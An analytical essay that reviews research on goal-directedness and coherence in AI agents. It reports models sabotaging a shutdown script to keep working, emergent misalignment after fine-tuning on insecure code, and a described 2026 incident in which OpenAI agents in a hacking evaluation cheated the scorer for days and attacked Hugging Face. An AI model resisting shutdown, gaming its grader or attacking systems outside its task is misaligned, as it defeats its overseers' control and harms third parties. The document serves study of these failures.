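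Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from a set of blocks. Separate tests of its skill at measuring, planning and stacking predict that it could build one 100 cm tall, but it builds one of 80 cm. The shortfall suggests that it didn't fully apply itself. If the tests had predicted 80 cm, the same tower would suggest that the agent was less skilful but doing its best.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks and found that most of them were not fully goal-directed. A paperclip maximizer would use every skill that led to more paperclips, so this result is some evidence that the models weren't maximizing their assigned goals. They could have had other goals that the tasks didn't serve, though a habit of stopping early seems a simpler explanation.

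Agents can also lose track of a goal while working towards it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues call this goal drift in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They gave agents competing goals, or had them pursue an instrumental goal before returning to their main one. For example, an agent that has to raise money for a project might keep making money when it should be spending it.

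All the agents tested drifted more from their goals when they had to adapt over a long period and when they were under pressure to change course, although some drifted much less than others. The researchers found evidence that the drift was partly caused by a tendency to continue familiar patterns, which grew stronger as the record of earlier work got longer.

The agent in the example has a long record of making money and goes on doing the same thing. This looks a little like Land's claim that means turn into ends, but the agent hasn't concluded that money is worth having for its own sake. A shorter record or a clear reminder might bring back the original goal, whereas an agent whose final goal had changed would ignore the reminder.

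*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the agent it examined coped well when researchers changed its surroundings without making the task harder, and when it had to achieve an instrumental goal first. However, harder tasks and irrelevant cues that resembled a goal affected its behaviour.

Unclear instructions can also make an agent appear to have a goal that it doesn't have. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schlatter and co-authors gave models a series of problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script to continue working. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that most of this resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems. The resistance was therefore probably due to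 ambiguity about which instruction to follow, rather than a drive to survive.

### Dividing errors into bias and variance

When an agent goes wrong, it may be pursuing the wrong goal consistently or behaving in a way that serves no goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each there is in models' mistakes. They usually collected at least 30 answers from a model to each question and divided its error into two parts:

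error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". If the total error is 1.0 and the variance is 0.8, the error-incoherence is 0.8 and most of the error comes from inconsistent answers. If the variance is only 0.1, the model mostly makes the same mistake each time.

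Researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming, and questions about AI safety. The models' errors were more inconsistent on questions they spent longer reasoning about.

Those questions tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared a model's repeated answers to the same question. When the model happened to reason for longer than its median time on that question, its errors were again more inconsistent, although its accuracy was about the same. This is the strongest result in the study, because the question's difficulty can't explain it.

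The effect of size is less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

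Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged. An agent acting in the world often can't correct itself this way, because it can't undo what it has done and try again.

Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, a paperclip maximizer would be an unlikely product of current methods. They make an exception for badly chosen training objectives, which could cause systematic errors even in very capable models.

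### What the measure leaves out

Error-incoherence is difficult to compare between more and less capable models, as a programming task with a single test shows. In this example, a program scores 1 if it passes the test and 0 if it fails.

| How often the model passes | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
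| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In this case the error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that nearly always succeeds gets a high score because its few failures are exceptions to its usual behaviour, and a model that always fails gets a score of zero. A more capable model can therefore have a higher score without being any more confused about its goals. Differences in pass rate don't explain the difference between longer and shorter answers to the same question, since their accuracy was similar.

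The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a similar objection. It gives the example of a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of this model's error would be inconsistent, but it would make so few mistakes that it could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. The post adds that a rock is extremely coherent by this definition. It also argues that in most of the experiments, incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger.

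In a reply to the post, a member of the research team agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing name and that some of the team's writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, defended the general approach because he expects measured trends in simple quantities to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. He also thought that having the nearly perfect model in the example would put people in a much better position.

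Even if the trends are reliable, they may not tell us whether a model has a stable goal. A student who is desperate to pass an exam may guess a different answer each time she sees the same hard question, though her goal stays the same. Another student may give the same wrong answer every time because he has misremembered a formula, not because he wants to fail. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with at least three different causes.

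Graham and colleagues tried to measure contradictions more directly. They wrote 175 short, clear questions on which a model was unlikely to be indifferent, because the stakes were high or one answer was obviously better. They asked each model every question 20 times. Another language model then sorted the answers into groups, separating any two that no single agent could sincerely agree with. If p_k is the fraction of answers in group k, the model's incoherence on that question is

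H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

H is zero if all 20 answers are compatible, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they divide evenly into two groups. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of positions, which is two in the second case.

The leading OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged an H of only 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. All 20 answers to a question were compatible for 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size.

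The researchers designed their test to detect only glaring contradictions, so they don't claim to have proved that these models are coherent. Even perfect consistency wouldn't show that a model had one final goal, because a kind and honest person can answer questions consistently for years while caring about many different things.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and co-authors found in 2025 that training a model to behave badly in one way can affect its other behaviour, which wouldn't happen if the model's values were independent of one another. They took a trained model and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on programming requests and answers. The answers contained code with security flaws but never mentioned the flaws.

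According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this training could make a model broadly misaligned when it answered open-ended questions about power, harm and society. The model could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so the training hadn't simply removed its safeguards. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment, and later researchers also produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

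Emergent misalignment supports critics who think values are connected to one another and to what a model knows. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment was broad but affected some questions more than others. They could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. This suggests the training used connections the model had already learned.

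One plausible explanation is that in human writing, people who secretly sabotage someone else's software tend to be malicious in other ways too, so a model trained to produce the sabotage may also adopt their other malicious traits. This fits well with Heylighen's view that models learn facts and values together from text.

But the same experiments undermine his hope that human values will guide whatever a model does. The model had learned from human writing and still knew what people consider wrong after the extra training, yet a small amount of that training changed its conduct. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that researchers could produce the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to a model's weights. So emergent misalignment shows a link among some values, but not between intelligence and good values.

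### Whether ability survives a change of values

Strong orthogonality implies that changing a model's values needn't reduce its ability. Some evidence about this comes from Graham and colleagues, who tested fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The model trained on insecure code lost 16 points. Another model, trained to exploit a task's stated measure of success without doing the work, lost 20, but a version whose training included more reasoning lost only 9. Most of the fine-tuned models lost none. The researchers don't list a loss for a model trained on innocuous facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, although it often answered as if it were Hitler.

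The two largest losses may not count against strong orthogonality, because both models had learned from examples of bad work, which could easily have made them worse at mathematics whatever happened to their values. To measure the effect of the values alone, researchers would need another model that had learned to do equally bad work for harmless reasons.

Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's values more directly. They used language models to simulate a citizens' assembly, with each citizen's profile based on US census data, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to match the assembly's preferences. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

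To protect the model's other abilities, the training also penalized changes in its internal activity when it processed ordinary text, and the researchers report that this preserved its performance. In open-ended questions, the model chose the option with the highest fitted utility 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before the training. The drop was modest, but the new values were also quite ordinary. Training a model to prefer paperclips to everything else would be a harder test, and would require measuring what the model did as well as what it said it preferred.

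A model can also keep its abilities without acquiring a coherent new set of values. When Graham and colleagues asked the original GPT-4.1 to describe itself 20 times, it took the same position every time. The insecure-code model gave five incompatible descriptions. The Hitler model was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. It seems to have learned to mention Hitler in many contexts more than to pursue his goals. On the 175 questions, the fine-tuned models' average incoherence was between 0.10 and 0.85 higher than that of the leading models.

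These models are therefore poor examples of a capable agent with an alien final goal. However, their incoherence may come from their narrow training rather than from their values. Graham and colleagues trained some models on economics answers with a left-wing slant and others on answers with a right-wing slant. These models were also less coherent than the original, but mixing ordinary data into the training restored their coherence. If the slants survived the mixing, the same original model yielded coherent models with opposite political leanings. That would be a mild example of what defenders of orthogonality expect, though Graham and colleagues ran only a few such trials.

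### Motive and persistence in the Hugging Face incident

Laboratory tests usually last minutes or hours, but in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents pursued an unwanted aim for days. During an evaluation of their hacking ability, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour. They published the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

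Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary that the agents found a way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours, then spent several days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents' motive was to understand how the scorer worked. The same piece reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, which is a reason for caution about motives inferred from what agents wrote.

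The agents kept returning to the same obstacle and trying to overcome it, so they hadn't failed by losing track of the task. This makes the incident a counterexample to the simple prediction that failures on long tasks will be inconsistent. But it also fits the exception that Hägele and colleagues made for badly chosen objectives, because an agent that tries to satisfy a scorer can fail systematically when the scorer doesn't measure what its designers want.

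The agents may have wanted a high score for its own sake, a possibility that Turner now leaves open for models that already know about graders. They may also have just wanted to finish the task. A reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the investigators, suggests that a system trying very hard to complete a task may find it useful to hide information or influence the evaluator.

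Neither interpretation requires a definite final goal. A lawyer can work on a case for months, overcome setbacks and forget about it a week after the verdict. While the case lasts, her files, colleagues and deadlines keep her attention on it. The agents had the same assignment throughout and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, which could have kept a temporary goal active for days. Shard theory allows for this, because a goal that depends on context can last as long as the context does.

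According to noze, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. The others may have had the same aim but no opportunity to act on it, so this doesn't prove that their goals were different. Still, we can't tell from the attack alone what all the agents wanted.

Researchers could learn more by giving the same agents long jobs in which earning a high score and finishing the task require different actions. An agent whose final goal was a high score would look for a way to get one even if doing so spoiled the work. An agent that wanted to finish the task would leave the scorer alone once cheating no longer helped it finish. If an agent behaved the first way in programming tests and the second way when writing a report, its goals would depend on the context, however persistently it pursued each one.
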